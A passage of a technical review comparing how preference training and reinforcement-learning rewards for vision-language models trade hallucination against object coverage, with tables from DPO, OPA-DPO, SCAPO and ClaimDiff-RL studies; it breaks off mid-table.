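| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 8.4% | 70.4% | 74.8% | 82.4 |
| | DPO | 7.7% | 59.0% | 66.5% | 77.3 |
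| | DA-DPO | 7.0% | 51.8% | 64.1% | 75.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-DPO's test | None | 7.6% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 66.3 |
| | CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 3.8% | 18.4% | 48.7% | 64.7 |
| | CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 3.0% | 14.7% | 46.6% | 63.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, OPA-DPO's test | None | 7.7% | 34.7% | 51.6% | 66.2 |
| | RLAIF-V | 3.0% | 16.2% | 50.4% | 66.3 |
| | OPA-DPO | 2.2% | 11.6% | 47.9% | 64.3 |

CHAIR fell for every trained model. Coverage also rose for DPO and DA-DPO on both LLaVA-1.5 models, and slightly for mDPO, so in these cases training shifted the precision-coverage curve.

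Some of these improvements do not show up in the caption-level rate. DPO barely changed that rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet the model named more of the objects present and a smaller share of its mentions were false. For the 13B model, the rate rose from 33.9% to 45.7% even though CHAIR fell slightly. This model named roughly 17% more objects, which gave each response more chances to contain an error. That explains only part of the rise, so the errors must also have spread across more responses.

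LLaVA-OneVision lost 8.3 points of coverage with DPO, while CHAIR fell by only 0.7 points. If errors were independent, naming fewer objects with no gain in accuracy would alone have reduced the caption-level rate from 70.4% to about 66%. DA-DPO lowered both CHAIR and coverage further. Its coverage was lower than DPO's on all three models, so its advantage over DPO on hallucination may partly come from being more selective.

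The token limits that Xing and colleagues tested offer a rough comparison for the models that lost coverage. Their shorter limit cut the share of false mentions by 52% and coverage by 17%. CLIP-DPO, CHAIR-DPO, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO cut CHAIR by 50–71% and coverage by only 2–10%, so they probably did more than shorten captions. DPO on OneVision cut CHAIR by 8% and coverage by 11%, a worse trade-off than the shorter limit. This comparison is only suggestive because Xing and colleagues used COCO and a different version of LLaVA.

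CHAIR-DPO and OPA-DPO look worse under the harmonic mean. With precision above 90% and coverage near 50%, one point of coverage affects the mean about as much as three points of precision. With β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight, CHAIR-DPO's milder setting raises the score from 79.8 to 80.5, but OneVision's score still falls with DPO, from 87.7 to 85.7.

### Why the same training had opposite effects

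Qiu and colleagues trained all three models with DPO on the same preference dataset, BPO. The range of object coverage across the models narrowed from 51.0–74.8% to 58.4–66.5%, because the two LLaVA-1.5 models gained coverage and OneVision lost it. One explanation is that training pulled each model towards the level of detail in the dataset's chosen responses, if those responses were more detailed than LLaVA-1.5's usual captions and less detailed than OneVision's. However, Qiu and colleagues also trained the models differently, updating all of OneVision's weights but only a small set of added weights in the LLaVA-1.5 models.

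CLIP-DPO's results fit this explanation. Ouali and colleagues used captions from MobileVLM-v2, a family of small models that cover only about 39% of AMBER's labelled objects. Training on these captions reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage from 51.0% to 47.8%. Coverage changed less consistently in the MobileVLM-v2 models, from 39.6% to 38.9%, from 38.7% to 41.5% and from 38.9% to 38.0%. The researchers paired captions of similar length, but they also removed long captions because CLIP handles short text better. Matching lengths within each pair may not preserve detail if both captions are short.

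The choice of dataset also matters when the model stays the same. DPO on VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V rated responses from several models, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage from 51.0% to 55.1%. DPO on human-annotated pairs from LLaVA-RLHF left it almost unchanged at 50.8%. Both runs used about 10,000 examples, far fewer than BPO's 180,000 pairs, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference from BPO's results.

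Qiu and colleagues also divided BPO into quarters by how much better CLIP rated the chosen response's fit to the image than the rejected one's. DPO training on the quarter with the largest gaps gave 55.0% coverage, compared with 61.1–62.7% for the other quarters. The caption-level hallucination rate stayed between 37.5% and 38.9% in all four runs, so a study that reported only this rate would miss most of the difference between the runs.

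### Pairs ranked by CHAIR alone

CHAIR-DPO trains a model to prefer whichever of two responses has the lower CHAIR, so it directly tests whether training on such pairs reduces coverage. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* reports results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and for LLaVA-MORE-8B, a similar model with a newer language model. Both lost coverage at all three values of β. LLaVA-MORE-8B's coverage fell from 53.2% to between 49.4% and 50.7%, while its CHAIR fell from 8.1% to between 2.6% and 3.4%.

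Discarding ties, for which the choice of winner was arbitrary, lowered both CHAIR and coverage in all six comparisons between the full and filtered data. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and β = 0.2, for example, CHAIR fell from 3.4% to 3.0% and coverage from 48.4% to 46.6%. A ranking that does not reward completeness would be expected to have this effect.

The ranking favoured low CHAIR, but it may not account for the whole loss, because the researchers also chose the final version of each model for its low CHAIR on 500 validation examples. An experiment that changes only the reward, such as the same-data comparison on Qwen2.5-VL, can better isolate the effect of the ranking.

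In one example from the paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B invented two other people and a chair when describing an image of a woman painting a wall. After preference training, the model left these out and mentioned the woman's glasses, which it had missed before, but it also dropped a couch that the researchers had not marked as false.

The CHAIR-DPO paper argues that its method balances hallucination and coverage well, and contrasts it with REVERSE, a resampling method. REVERSE has a caption-level hallucination rate of 10.2%, but its coverage is 26.9%, about half the base model's. CHAIR-DPO looks moderate beside REVERSE, but MFPO, another preference-training method in the same table, does better, with 55.7% coverage and a CHAIR of 4.1%. MFPO's harmonic mean is 70.5, compared with 64.7 for the best CHAIR-DPO setting on this model.

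### What the stages of OPA-DPO contribute

OPA-DPO, introduced in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, trains a model in two stages. Before the first stage, the model writes responses, and GPT-4V corrects their errors with as few changes as possible. The first stage fine-tunes the model to imitate the corrected responses and a set of reference responses. This is meant to make the corrected responses more probable, because a model learns little from DPO when it would almost never write the chosen response. The second stage applies DPO, with the original responses as the rejected ones.

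The paper tests the stages separately and together, using 4,800 examples:

| Training | 7B: responses with a false object | 7B: coverage | 13B: responses with a false object | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

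Fine-tuning on corrected responses reduced hallucination and increased object coverage in both models. DPO reduced hallucination further but lowered coverage to below its original level. For the 7B model, fine-tuning alone achieved almost the same caption-level hallucination rate as DPO alone and covered 4.8 points more of the labelled objects, although DPO alone had a lower CHAIR score (3.8% compared with 5.6%).

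The researchers acknowledge that the final model is slightly conservative and may omit ambiguous details, and its yes/no answers support this. On the hardest version of POPE, the 7B model's precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Since half the questions concern objects that are present, these figures imply that the model confirmed about 68% of present objects, down from 80%, and denied about 97% of absent objects, up from 90%.

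A model can score well on AMBER and still repeat itself, as one of the paper's ablations (tests that remove part of a method) shows. When trained without the part of the loss that compares original and damaged images, the 13B model had 53.1% coverage and a caption-level rate of 16.9%, both better than before training. But in 17.1% of its responses, it repeated a phrase or sentence without stopping. Repeating correctly named objects does not worsen either score.

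### How much detail RLAIF-V keeps

In RLAIF-V, the model being trained writes both responses in each pair, and another open model judges which contains fewer hallucinations. *RLAIF-V* (2024) reports that this training cut LLaVA-1.5's object hallucination on Object HalBench by 80.7%. Two later papers tested the released model on AMBER and found little loss of coverage. In OPA-DPO's test, coverage fell from 51.6% to 50.4% while CHAIR fell from 7.7% to 3.0%. In *OViP*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw coverage fall from 50.0% to 49.8% and CHAIR from 7.1% to 3.1%.

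Results were less favourable on Object HalBench, where Liu and colleagues added a score that combines precision and coverage. The score fell from 72.4 to 69.8 for RLAIF-V and further, to 63.3, for OPA-DPO. Far fewer of the two models' responses contained a false object, so the drop probably came from lost coverage. Object HalBench calls for more detail than AMBER does, so AMBER may understate how much a model leaves out when the user wants a full description.

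### Two coverage figures for HA-DPO

HA-DPO, the third method that Qiu and colleagues list, is missing from the main table because its published coverage figures conflict. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, introduced the method. They had GPT-4 correct a model's descriptions and then rewrite the correct and incorrect versions in the same style, so that DPO would not learn differences in style. Their main experiments did not use AMBER, so both conflicting figures come from later papers:

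| Source of the result | CHAIR | Responses with a false object | Coverage | Coverage of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouali and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues | 7.2% | 19.7% | 33.6% | 51.0% |
| CHAIR-DPO's comparison | 6.7% | 30.9% | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| OPA-DPO's retest | 7.8% | 35.6% | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| Liu and colleagues' retest | 5.6% | – | 49.4% | 50.0% |

The 33.6% in Qiu and colleagues' table also appears in Ouali and colleagues' earlier table, and AMBER's other three scores are identical too, so the two tables almost certainly report the same measurement. Both groups that retested the released model found that its coverage was close to the base model's, which matches the result of CHAIR-DPO's comparison.

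Other results also make 33.6% doubtful. When Zhao and colleagues applied HA-DPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 36.7% to 34.0%. In Ouali and colleagues' own image-classification test, average accuracy was nearly the same for HA-DPO (39.7%) and the base model (40.0%). Yet Ouali and colleagues reported that recall on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 62.4% to 98.4%. Liu and colleagues retested HA-DPO on these questions and found almost no change, with an F1 of 85.4 against the base model's 85.5.

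Different model weights, prompts or output settings could have caused the discrepancy, but the published tables don't show the cause. Coverage of 49–52% is the better estimate. The 33.6% figure should not count as evidence that HA-DPO removes a third of the detail.

### OViP and scores that reward completeness

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have overlooked how often preference training makes responses less informative, and they add a harmonic mean of precision and coverage to AMBER. They also call omission a form of hallucination, but keeping the two errors separate is more useful because they have different causes. Still, their combined score changes the ranking of methods. Among the methods they tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B, OPA-DPO has the lowest CHAIR, at 2.4%, but also the lowest harmonic mean, at 61.8.

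The OViP method creates new training pairs as the model changes. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a text-only language model scores them against a reference answer. OViP forms pairs from responses with clearly different scores. It also generates an image that matches the rejected response, so that the model learns to prefer the chosen response with the original image.

On AMBER, after two passes through the data, LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage rose from 50.0% to 51.6% and its CHAIR fell from 7.1% to 4.0%. The 13B model's coverage rose more, from 51.0% to 53.7%, and its CHAIR fell from 6.5% to 3.6%. These results indicate that the curve shifted. On Object HalBench, the 13B model's combined score hardly changed, going from 76.7 to 76.8.

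Generating new responses during training may explain part of OViP's advantage. On the same starting data, ordinary DPO with fixed pairs reduced the 7B model's coverage to 48.9%, but DPO kept coverage above 50% when Liu and colleagues created the pairs during training. Models trained with the same method can also differ in how much detail they preserve. The mDPO model that Liu and colleagues trained on the fixed data had 48.6% coverage, while the original mDPO model had 52.4%.

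Liu and colleagues also combine five benchmarks into an index of hallucination reduction, which is harder to interpret. For the 7B model, the index expresses each method's gains as a fraction of OViP's gains after two passes. OViP therefore scores 10 by construction, and a benchmark on which it improved only slightly has a large influence on other methods' scores.

### How far the tables are comparable

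Even before preference training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores vary between papers, from 50.0% to 51.7% for coverage, 7.1% to 7.8% for CHAIR and 34.7% to 36.4% for the caption-level rate. Prompts, software and decoding can affect these numbers. OPA-DPO's developers used greedy decoding for every model they tested, but for methods without released weights they copied results from other papers. mDPO's gain of 1.4 points in Qiu and colleagues' table is smaller than the 1.7-point spread in the base model's coverage, so it is weak evidence of increased coverage.

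Small changes in these rates could also be sampling error. With AMBER's 1,004 images, a caption-level rate near 35% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. The 0.7-point fall for LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO is well within that margin, but OneVision's 11.4-point fall exceeds it. *HALMES* uses only the first 300 images, which widens the margin to more than five points.

Training runs also vary. Qiu and colleagues repeated their analysis of rewards during training with three random seeds and found little variation. But their benchmark table has only one value for each model, so a second run could change the order of methods that differ by only a point or two.

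Many headline results omit object coverage. *DAMA* (2025) highlights reductions of more than 90% on Object HalBench and an F1 of 88.1 on AMBER's yes/no questions. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) uses CHAIR to judge AMBER's descriptions. A model could do well on all these measures while naming fewer objects in its captions. More recent work, such as *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, does measure coverage.

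AMBER can also make a detailed model look less accurate than it is. Liu and colleagues found that its fixed word list sometimes marks correct terms, such as "vehicles" in one street scene, as hallucinations, and that this happens more often when responses are varied and informative.

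## Experiments with rewards based on objects

Published before-and-after tables can show that coverage fell but rarely why, because the methods they compare also differ in training data, algorithm and amount of training. A stronger design trains the same model on the same images with the same algorithm and changes only the reward, so any difference in coverage comes from the reward. Two studies from 2026 use this design or come close to it. Both count objects and compare rewards that only penalise false objects with rewards that also credit true ones.

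### Two rewards for InstructBLIP

Nguyen and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea trained InstructBLIP, the 2023 model from the skier example, on COCO photographs. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm older than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces tokens that lead to a higher reward than predicted, whereas GRPO compares each caption with others of the same image. A program computes the reward only after the caption is complete, by comparing the objects it mentions with COCO's labels. A KL penalty applies at every token.

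The researchers froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only a *soft prompt*, a set of 20 vectors placed before the user's instruction as if they were extra words. These vectors make up about 0.01% of the model's weights. Training so few weights can hardly teach a model to recognise new objects, so any gain in accuracy probably comes from better use of what the model already extracts from the image.

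One reward was precision (1 − CHAIR_i). The other was the harmonic mean of precision and recall (coverage), which Nguyen and colleagues call the Object Consistency Score. Both lie between 0 and 1, so neither could outweigh the KL penalty just by having a larger scale. The last column of the table comes from the published averages.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with a false object | Harmonic mean |
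|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% | 72.1 |
| Precision only | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 33.8 |
| Precision and recall | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% | 80.1 |

The model rewarded for precision alone scored half a point higher on precision than the model trained with the combined reward, but 50 points lower on recall. It named less than a third as many of the objects present.

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of objects a model names for each labelled object in the image. In a photograph with ten labelled objects, the untrained model would name about 9.8 objects, 7.1 of them present and 2.7 absent. The model trained with the precision reward would name 2.1 present and 0.1 absent, and the one trained with the combined reward would name 7.0 present and 0.5 absent. The precision reward therefore removed about two correct objects for every false one, while the combined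 reward removed almost only false ones.

This incentive follows from how CHAIR is calculated. The KL penalty in the method's standard reward evidently didn't prevent the collapse.

The combined reward did more than make the model selective. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to make the untrained model more careful by adding instructions such as "Describe only what is clearly visible in the image". The share of false mentions fell from 25.8% to 20.9%, and coverage fell from 71.3% to 63.1%. The trained model reached 6.8% with 70.2% coverage, far better on both measures. (The base model's rate is 25.8% in this test and 27.1% in the reward comparison. Two similar requests for a detailed description produced almost the same two figures, so the wording of the prompt may explain the gap.)

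A model can reach a low hallucination rate without training, so a low rate alone proves little. When asked to "Generate a short caption of the image", the untrained model had a false-mention rate of only 2.4%, lower than either trained model's.

The reward comparison covers one model and one dataset. With the combined reward, the share of false mentions also fell from 22.5% to 7.7% for LLaVA, and from 22.3% to 15.6% for InstructBLIP on Visual Genome, a dataset with denser object labels. The paper doesn't report coverage for either result, so they don't confirm that the reward protects detail elsewhere. Coverage is also missing for a test in which an object detector replaced COCO's human labels. False mentions fell to 7.8%, nearly as low as with the human labels, but training with a detector that misses objects could also lead the model to leave them out, which only coverage would show.

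### What the shorter captions left out

Even with the combined reward, the average caption shrank from 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the shorter captions lost no essential information, because the model mostly dropped redundant or invented details.

Their own figures support them for COCO's 80 classes. By the calculation above, the number of objects named fell by 23%, close to the 26% fall in length, and nearly all of the dropped objects were hallucinated. The evidence is thin for everything else, such as colours, positions and objects without a COCO class.

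The paper also cites general measures of caption quality, which compare captions with human-written ones. SPICE, which compares objects, attributes and relations, rose from 10.9% to 11.0%. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, rose from 85.8% to 86.9%. But COCO's human captions are single sentences about the main subject. A detailed description could drop every mention of the background without becoming less similar to such a sentence, and it might even become more similar. The discussion also cites METEOR, another measure of overlap, but the paper's results tables contain no METEOR scores.

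Nguyen and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere in the paper, warning that METEOR can favour short captions when the human ones are short. They still trained another version with METEOR and BERTScore added to the reward. Its BLEU score rose to 6.6% and its SPICE score to 14.6%, while false mentions stayed at 6.9%. This version may describe images better, or it may have learned to write like a COCO annotator. The length and recall of its captions would help show which, but the paper doesn't report them.

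Some of the printed examples show a loss of detail. In one, InstructBLIP described a toilet on the ground beside an old couch, with stacks of boxes and bags around it and a television and stairs nearby. The researchers marked the couch, television and stairs as false. The new caption omits all three, along with the boxes and bags, which they hadn't marked. COCO has no class for boxes, so removing the boxes could not affect the reward or the recall score. The new caption adds that the toilet is white, in a junkyard and apparently in pieces. In another example, the new caption of a narrow street omits the balconies and adds the phrase "adding to the vibrant atmosphere", which uses tokens without describing anything.

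The claim therefore holds for the objects that the reward counted. For other details it remains untested, and a few examples count against it.

### Labels for absent objects

Long and colleagues used a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They suspected that sparse labels and shared credit cause on-policy training to shorten a model's responses. They addressed the sparse labels with DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence), which covers 5,000 images from COCO's training set. None of these images appear in the tests.

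To choose the vocabulary, the researchers had the model describe the training images and collected the objects it mentioned. GPT-5.5 grouped these into a draft list. The researchers then kept objects that came up often, could be checked by looking at the image, and overlapped little with one another. The final vocabulary has 160 object labels with 894 synonyms and word forms.

Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, then judged whether each of the 160 objects was visible in each image, making 800,000 decisions in total. It marked an average of 10.75 objects per image as present and explicitly marked the rest as absent. The researchers wrote special instructions for cases where the model struggled. For example, it had to decide on chairs and benches at the same time and count a row of separate stadium seats as chairs.

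These labels give every listed object a definite status, but the judge is told to answer "unsupported" when unsure. A real but blurred object can therefore count as a hallucination.

The human check also provides limited evidence that the labels are accurate. For each label, the researchers examined 30 random images, revised the instructions if they found an error, and repeated this with new images until they found none. Finding no errors in 30 images is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. In addition, 76 of the 160 labels are marked present in fewer than 100 images, or 2% of the dataset. For each of these labels, more than half of all random samples of 30 would contain no image with the object, so the check mostly confirms that rare objects are correctly marked absent.

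### How SCAPO scores a caption

The training method, SCAPO (Subsentence-level Credit Assignment for on-Policy Optimization), splits each caption into short parts, roughly clauses, and scores each part separately. With the settings Long and colleagues used, the reward for a part is

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it names any false object}\\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no listed object}\\ +1 & \text{if it names at least one new true object and no false one}\\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats true objects}\end{cases}$$

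An object is new if no earlier part of the caption has named it. Suppose the model describes the kitchen photograph as follows: "A kettle sits on a table, the kettle is near the edge of the table, a stove stands beside a refrigerator, a window lets in light, and the room feels homely." If DOPA lists all five objects, the parts receive these scores.

| Part | Listed objects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
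| A kettle sits on a table | Two new, both true | +1 |
| the kettle is near the edge of the table | Two repeated | 0 |
| a stove stands beside a refrigerator | One true, one false | −1 |
| a window lets in light | One new, true | +1 |
| and the room feels homely | None | −0.1 |

Every token in a part receives that part's reward as its advantage. Training therefore makes the mention of the window more likely even though the caption contains an error, which a single reward for the whole caption wouldn't guarantee. SCAPO also doesn't compare captions with each other as GRPO does, so a correct part gets +1 even if all eight captions of the image contain it.

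The credit is still not exact. The stove loses probability along with the refrigerator because the same part names both. The stove also counts as already mentioned, so a later part that correctly names only the stove would earn nothing.

The reward values imply how sure the model should be before it names an object. A part with one new object has a positive expected reward if that object is more likely than not to be in the image. If a part has two new objects and errors are independent, each object needs a probability above 71%, because one mistake makes the whole part count as wrong. A second correct object adds nothing to the reward, so the safest habit is to give each object its own short clause. This reward still gives the model much more room to name objects it is fairly sure of than rewarding precision alone would.

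Leaving out some true details still raises the reward, because a true clause that names only objects outside the 160 labels gets −0.1, the same as empty commentary. A clause that describes a blue kettle as red still gets +1.

### What happened during training

Long and colleagues compared SCAPO with three alternatives over the course of training. When they gave each response a single penalty for its share of false objects, that share dropped to 4%, but coverage collapsed. When they used the harmonic mean of precision and coverage as the single reward, coverage rose, but the share of false objects also rose, to 17%. When they gave credit to individual objects instead of clauses, both coverage and hallucination rose erratically. With SCAPO, coverage rose steadily while the hallucination rate stayed under control.

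The first curve repeats the KAIST result on a newer model. The second seems to contradict it, since the same kind of combined reward had sharply reduced false mentions in InstructBLIP. One likely reason is that the two models started with different balances of precision and coverage. When the reward is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and coverage (C), a one-point gain in coverage raises it (P/C)² times as much as a one-point gain in precision. InstructBLIP began with 72.9% precision and 71.3% recall, so gains in either had about the same effect. On DOPA's labels, Qwen2.5-VL began with 88.2% precision and 50.5% coverage, so a gain in coverage had about three times the effect. Such a model can raise its reward by guessing. The algorithms and the number of trainable weights also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as training Qwen2.5-VL with a score that weights precision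 more heavily.

Counting individual facts provides a check that is not limited to the 160 labels. Long and colleagues applied FaithScore to responses to four kinds of request, including responses from models trained on DOPA's labels with GRPO and its variant DAPO. In detailed descriptions, the untrained model stated an average of 41.63 facts. GRPO reduced this by 24% to 31.65 and DAPO by 42% to 24.31, while their FaithScores rose. SCAPO had a higher FaithScore than either and stated about as many facts as the untrained model.

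This is good evidence that SCAPO avoids a general loss of content. But coverage of objects on the benchmark rose considerably with SCAPO, and the total number of facts didn't. The extra objects may have replaced colours, positions or other details that earn no reward. This is only a possibility, because the two measurements don't use identical requests. Counting facts by type would show whether it happened.

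### Results on Qwen2.5-VL

The benchmark comparison includes DPO and OPA-DPO, which the researchers trained on pairs of Qwen2.5-VL's own responses, with Qwen3.6-27B as the annotator. The first three result columns show the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. The COCO and DOPA columns use the same photographs with different labels.

| Training | AMBER | COCO labels | DOPA labels | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
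|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 83.9% |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 71.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 53.9 | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 | 83.8% |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 83.1% |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 87.4% |

Training with GRPO or DAPO made the captions worse. Long and colleagues don't report coverage separately for these two methods, but the scores limit what it can be. If GRPO's precision was at least as high as the base model's, its coverage on DOPA's labels fell from 50.5% to 35–36%. For DAPO, the same calculation gives about 20%.

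OPA-DPO also reduced coverage on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, but the loss on Qwen2.5-VL looks larger. If we again assume that precision didn't fall, coverage on AMBER dropped from 64.0% to between 51% and 53%.

DPO improved all three caption scores, but its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell by 12 points. A tendency to say "yes" could explain the drop. According to Wang and colleagues, who built AMBER, about a third of its 14,216 questions ask whether an object is present, and the answer to all of these is "no". The comparison doesn't include DPO's precision and recall on the questions, so another cause is possible. Either way, a good combined score for captions doesn't guarantee that a model answers direct questions well.

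Training accounts for only half a point of the apparent 3.5-point gain in SCAPO's own yes/no result. The SCAPO model wrote a description of the image before answering and used it as an aid. This aid alone raised the untrained model's score from 83.9% to 86.9%.

The caption gains are more solid, but they come mainly from naming more real objects. On AMBER, the share of mentions that are false barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%, while coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%. For every 100 labelled objects in the images, the base model's captions correctly mentioned 64 and added about 3.3 that weren't there. The SCAPO model's captions correctly mentioned 73 and added about 3.7. The number of false mentions stayed at 11.4 with COCO's labels and rose from 6.8 to 7.2 with DOPA's. The hallucination rate fell on those two sets because true mentions increased.

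This is an improvement by the equal-coverage standard. Each description gives the reader more information, but the number of false statements in it does not fall.

### Labels and credit assignment

Long and colleagues ran SCAPO twice, once with COCO's labels and once with DOPA's, to isolate the effect of the labels. Each cell shows the share of false mentions, then coverage.

| Labels in training | Tested on COCO labels | Tested on DOPA labels | Tested on AMBER |
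|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.1%, 64.3% | 11.8%, 50.5% | 4.9%, 64.0% |
| COCO | 13.9%, 78.8% | 11.6%, 52.0% | 4.6%, 66.1% |
| DOPA | 13.4%, 73.7% | 9.4%, 69.6% | 4.8%, 73.2% |

The model learned to mention the objects included in the labels used for the reward. Training with COCO's labels raised coverage of COCO's classes by 14.5 points but coverage of DOPA's broader list by only 1.5. Training with DOPA's labels raised both kinds of coverage substantially. It also raised the score on AMBER by 9.2 points, compared with 2.1 for COCO's labels.

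Coverage didn't fall on any test, even with the sparse labels, so sparse labels alone don't make a model describe less. Dense labels alone don't prevent this either, since the models trained on DOPA with GRPO and DAPO lost coverage. In these experiments, whether the model describes less depends on the reward and how training distributes it, while which objects it adds depends largely on the labels.

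It is less certain how much of this is due to credit assignment. Long and colleagues write that the on-policy methods differ only in how they calculate advantages, but they don't specify how GRPO and DAPO turn DOPA's labels into one reward per response. If that reward mainly penalised false objects, much of the lost coverage would come from the reward itself, as it did with InstructBLIP. The training curve for the combined reward is the better comparison, because that reward includes coverage. With it, response-level credit led to too many false objects rather than too few true ones.

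The researchers also changed individual terms of SCAPO's reward and tested the results on MMHal-Bench:

| Version | Average rating | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.26 | 39.6% |
| True objects can offset false ones | 3.48 | 33.3% |
| Full reward for repeated objects | 3.41 | 37.5% |
| No penalty for parts without objects | 3.46 | 34.4% |
| SCAPO | 3.52 | 33.3% |

The full method has the best rating, but the difference between 34.4% and 33.3% is one answer out of 96, and the difference between 37.5% and 33.3% is four. The rule that one false object cancels a part's true ones did not change the hallucination rate. The extra reward for repetition is the most likely of the three changes to do harm, which makes sense because it encourages the model to add words without adding information.

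SCAPO doesn't seem to damage general ability. Of seven scores on five general benchmarks, only one fell, from 84.8 to 84.4 on a version of MMBench, a multiple-choice test. The score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, stayed at 53.8, and the rest rose slightly. Long and colleagues didn't run these benchmarks on the GRPO or DPO models, so the results can't show whether scoring captions clause by clause protected the model.

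### Limits of the object experiments

Both studies evaluate their models with measures close to the training reward. InstructBLIP was trained on the precision and recall of COCO's 80 classes and then evaluated on the same quantities. SCAPO's combined score rose by 14.5 points with DOPA's labels, but by 6.4 with COCO's and 6.3 on AMBER, so part of the largest gain is probably specific to the training vocabulary. SCAPO's training also used AMBER's exact prompt, "Describe this image."

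The training and test images are similar too. Both main experiments trained on COCO photographs. AMBER's images come from COCO's test set and Unsplash, a free photo library, and Wang and colleagues chose pictures with clear content and well-defined objects. AMBER covers more object types than COCO, with 337, but its results are little evidence of how a model handles documents, medical scans or blurred photographs. *FINER* (2026) describes reliance on COCO as a common limitation of hallucination benchmarks.

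The full reward comparisons cover only InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Long and colleagues also applied SCAPO to the newer Qwen3-VL, where the combined score rose from 76.0 to 78.8 on AMBER and from 67.1 to 73.1 with DOPA's labels. These gains are less than half those on Qwen2.5-VL, and the paper doesn't report precision and coverage separately or test GRPO on Qwen3-VL.

Nguyen and colleagues trained each model once and acknowledge that they didn't measure how results vary between runs. Long and colleagues report one value per method. A 50-point loss of recall is far too large to be due to variation between runs, but differences of a point or two between methods could be.

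Neither reward measures whether the model describes an object correctly. Rewards based on claims can, but the model still has an incentive to leave things out. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that a model can improve a single overall reward by saying less. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding only the correctness of claims raised correctness on a text-reading benchmark from 82.3 to 83.6, while completeness fell from 50.2 to 40.5.

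## Experiments with rewards based on claims and usefulness

Several recent methods score individual claims instead of objects, or test how useful a caption is for a given purpose. Some of these rewards make the model say too little, while others make it say too much, including things that are not in the image.

### How ClaimDiff-RL scores a caption

*ClaimDiff-RL*, published in May 2026, applies GRPO to Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to imitate long captions that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had written for two million images. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight captions for each of 10,000 images. Gemini then compares each caption with a reference caption that it wrote for the same image.

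Gemini first lists concrete differences between the two captions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs. It then checks the image and decides for each difference whether the model's caption is right, the reference is right, both are, or neither is. A detail that only one caption mentions also counts as a difference, so omissions show up as errors. The reference mainly helps Gemini find details to check, and the model is not penalised for correctly contradicting it.

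Each error gets a type, such as a wrong count, and a severity. By default, a false claim has a weight of 1.6, a missing or incomplete detail 1.25, and a fault of style 1. If D is the number of differences, E_m the total weight of the errors in the model's caption, E_r the same total for the reference and w_max the largest weight, the two versions of the reward are

$$R_{\text{relative}}=\frac12-\frac12\,\text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{E_m-E_r}{w_{\max}D},\,-1,\,1\right)\qquad R_{\text{actor-only}}=1-\frac{E_m}{w_{\max}D}$$

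"Clamp" keeps the fraction between −1 and 1, and the "actor" is the model in training. Suppose Gemini finds four differences between two captions of the kitchen photograph. The model's caption mentions a refrigerator that isn't there and leaves out the window, the reference caption leaves out the shelf, and both captions are right about the fourth point. Then E_m is 2.85, E_r is 1.25 and w_max D is 6.4. The relative reward is 0.375 and the actor-only reward is 0.555.

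The relative reward encourages detail more than the actor-only reward does. If the model correctly mentions something that the reference lacks, the omission counts against the reference and the model's reward rises. Under the actor-only reward, extra detail helps only by making errors a smaller share of the differences, so it can't help a caption with no errors, which already has the maximum reward of 1.

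If Gemini finds no differences, both versions give a fixed neutral reward. Without this rule, a short, noncommittal caption could earn the maximum reward because it contains nothing for the judge to dispute.

### What happens with one overall score

For comparison, the researchers had Gemini give each caption a single score from 0 to 10, either with the reference caption or with the image alone. The starting model, training images and algorithm stayed the same. With both versions of the score, hallucinations fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and omitted more facts, especially without the reference. The training reward rose faster than with the claim-based rewards, so the score alone did not show that captions were losing information.

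The table shows the effect on CAPability, which tests captions for individual annotated facts, and on five visual question answering benchmarks. The CAPability columns show F1 scores.

| Training | CAPability, average | CAPability, counting | Question answering, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.0 | 43.5 | 66.9 |
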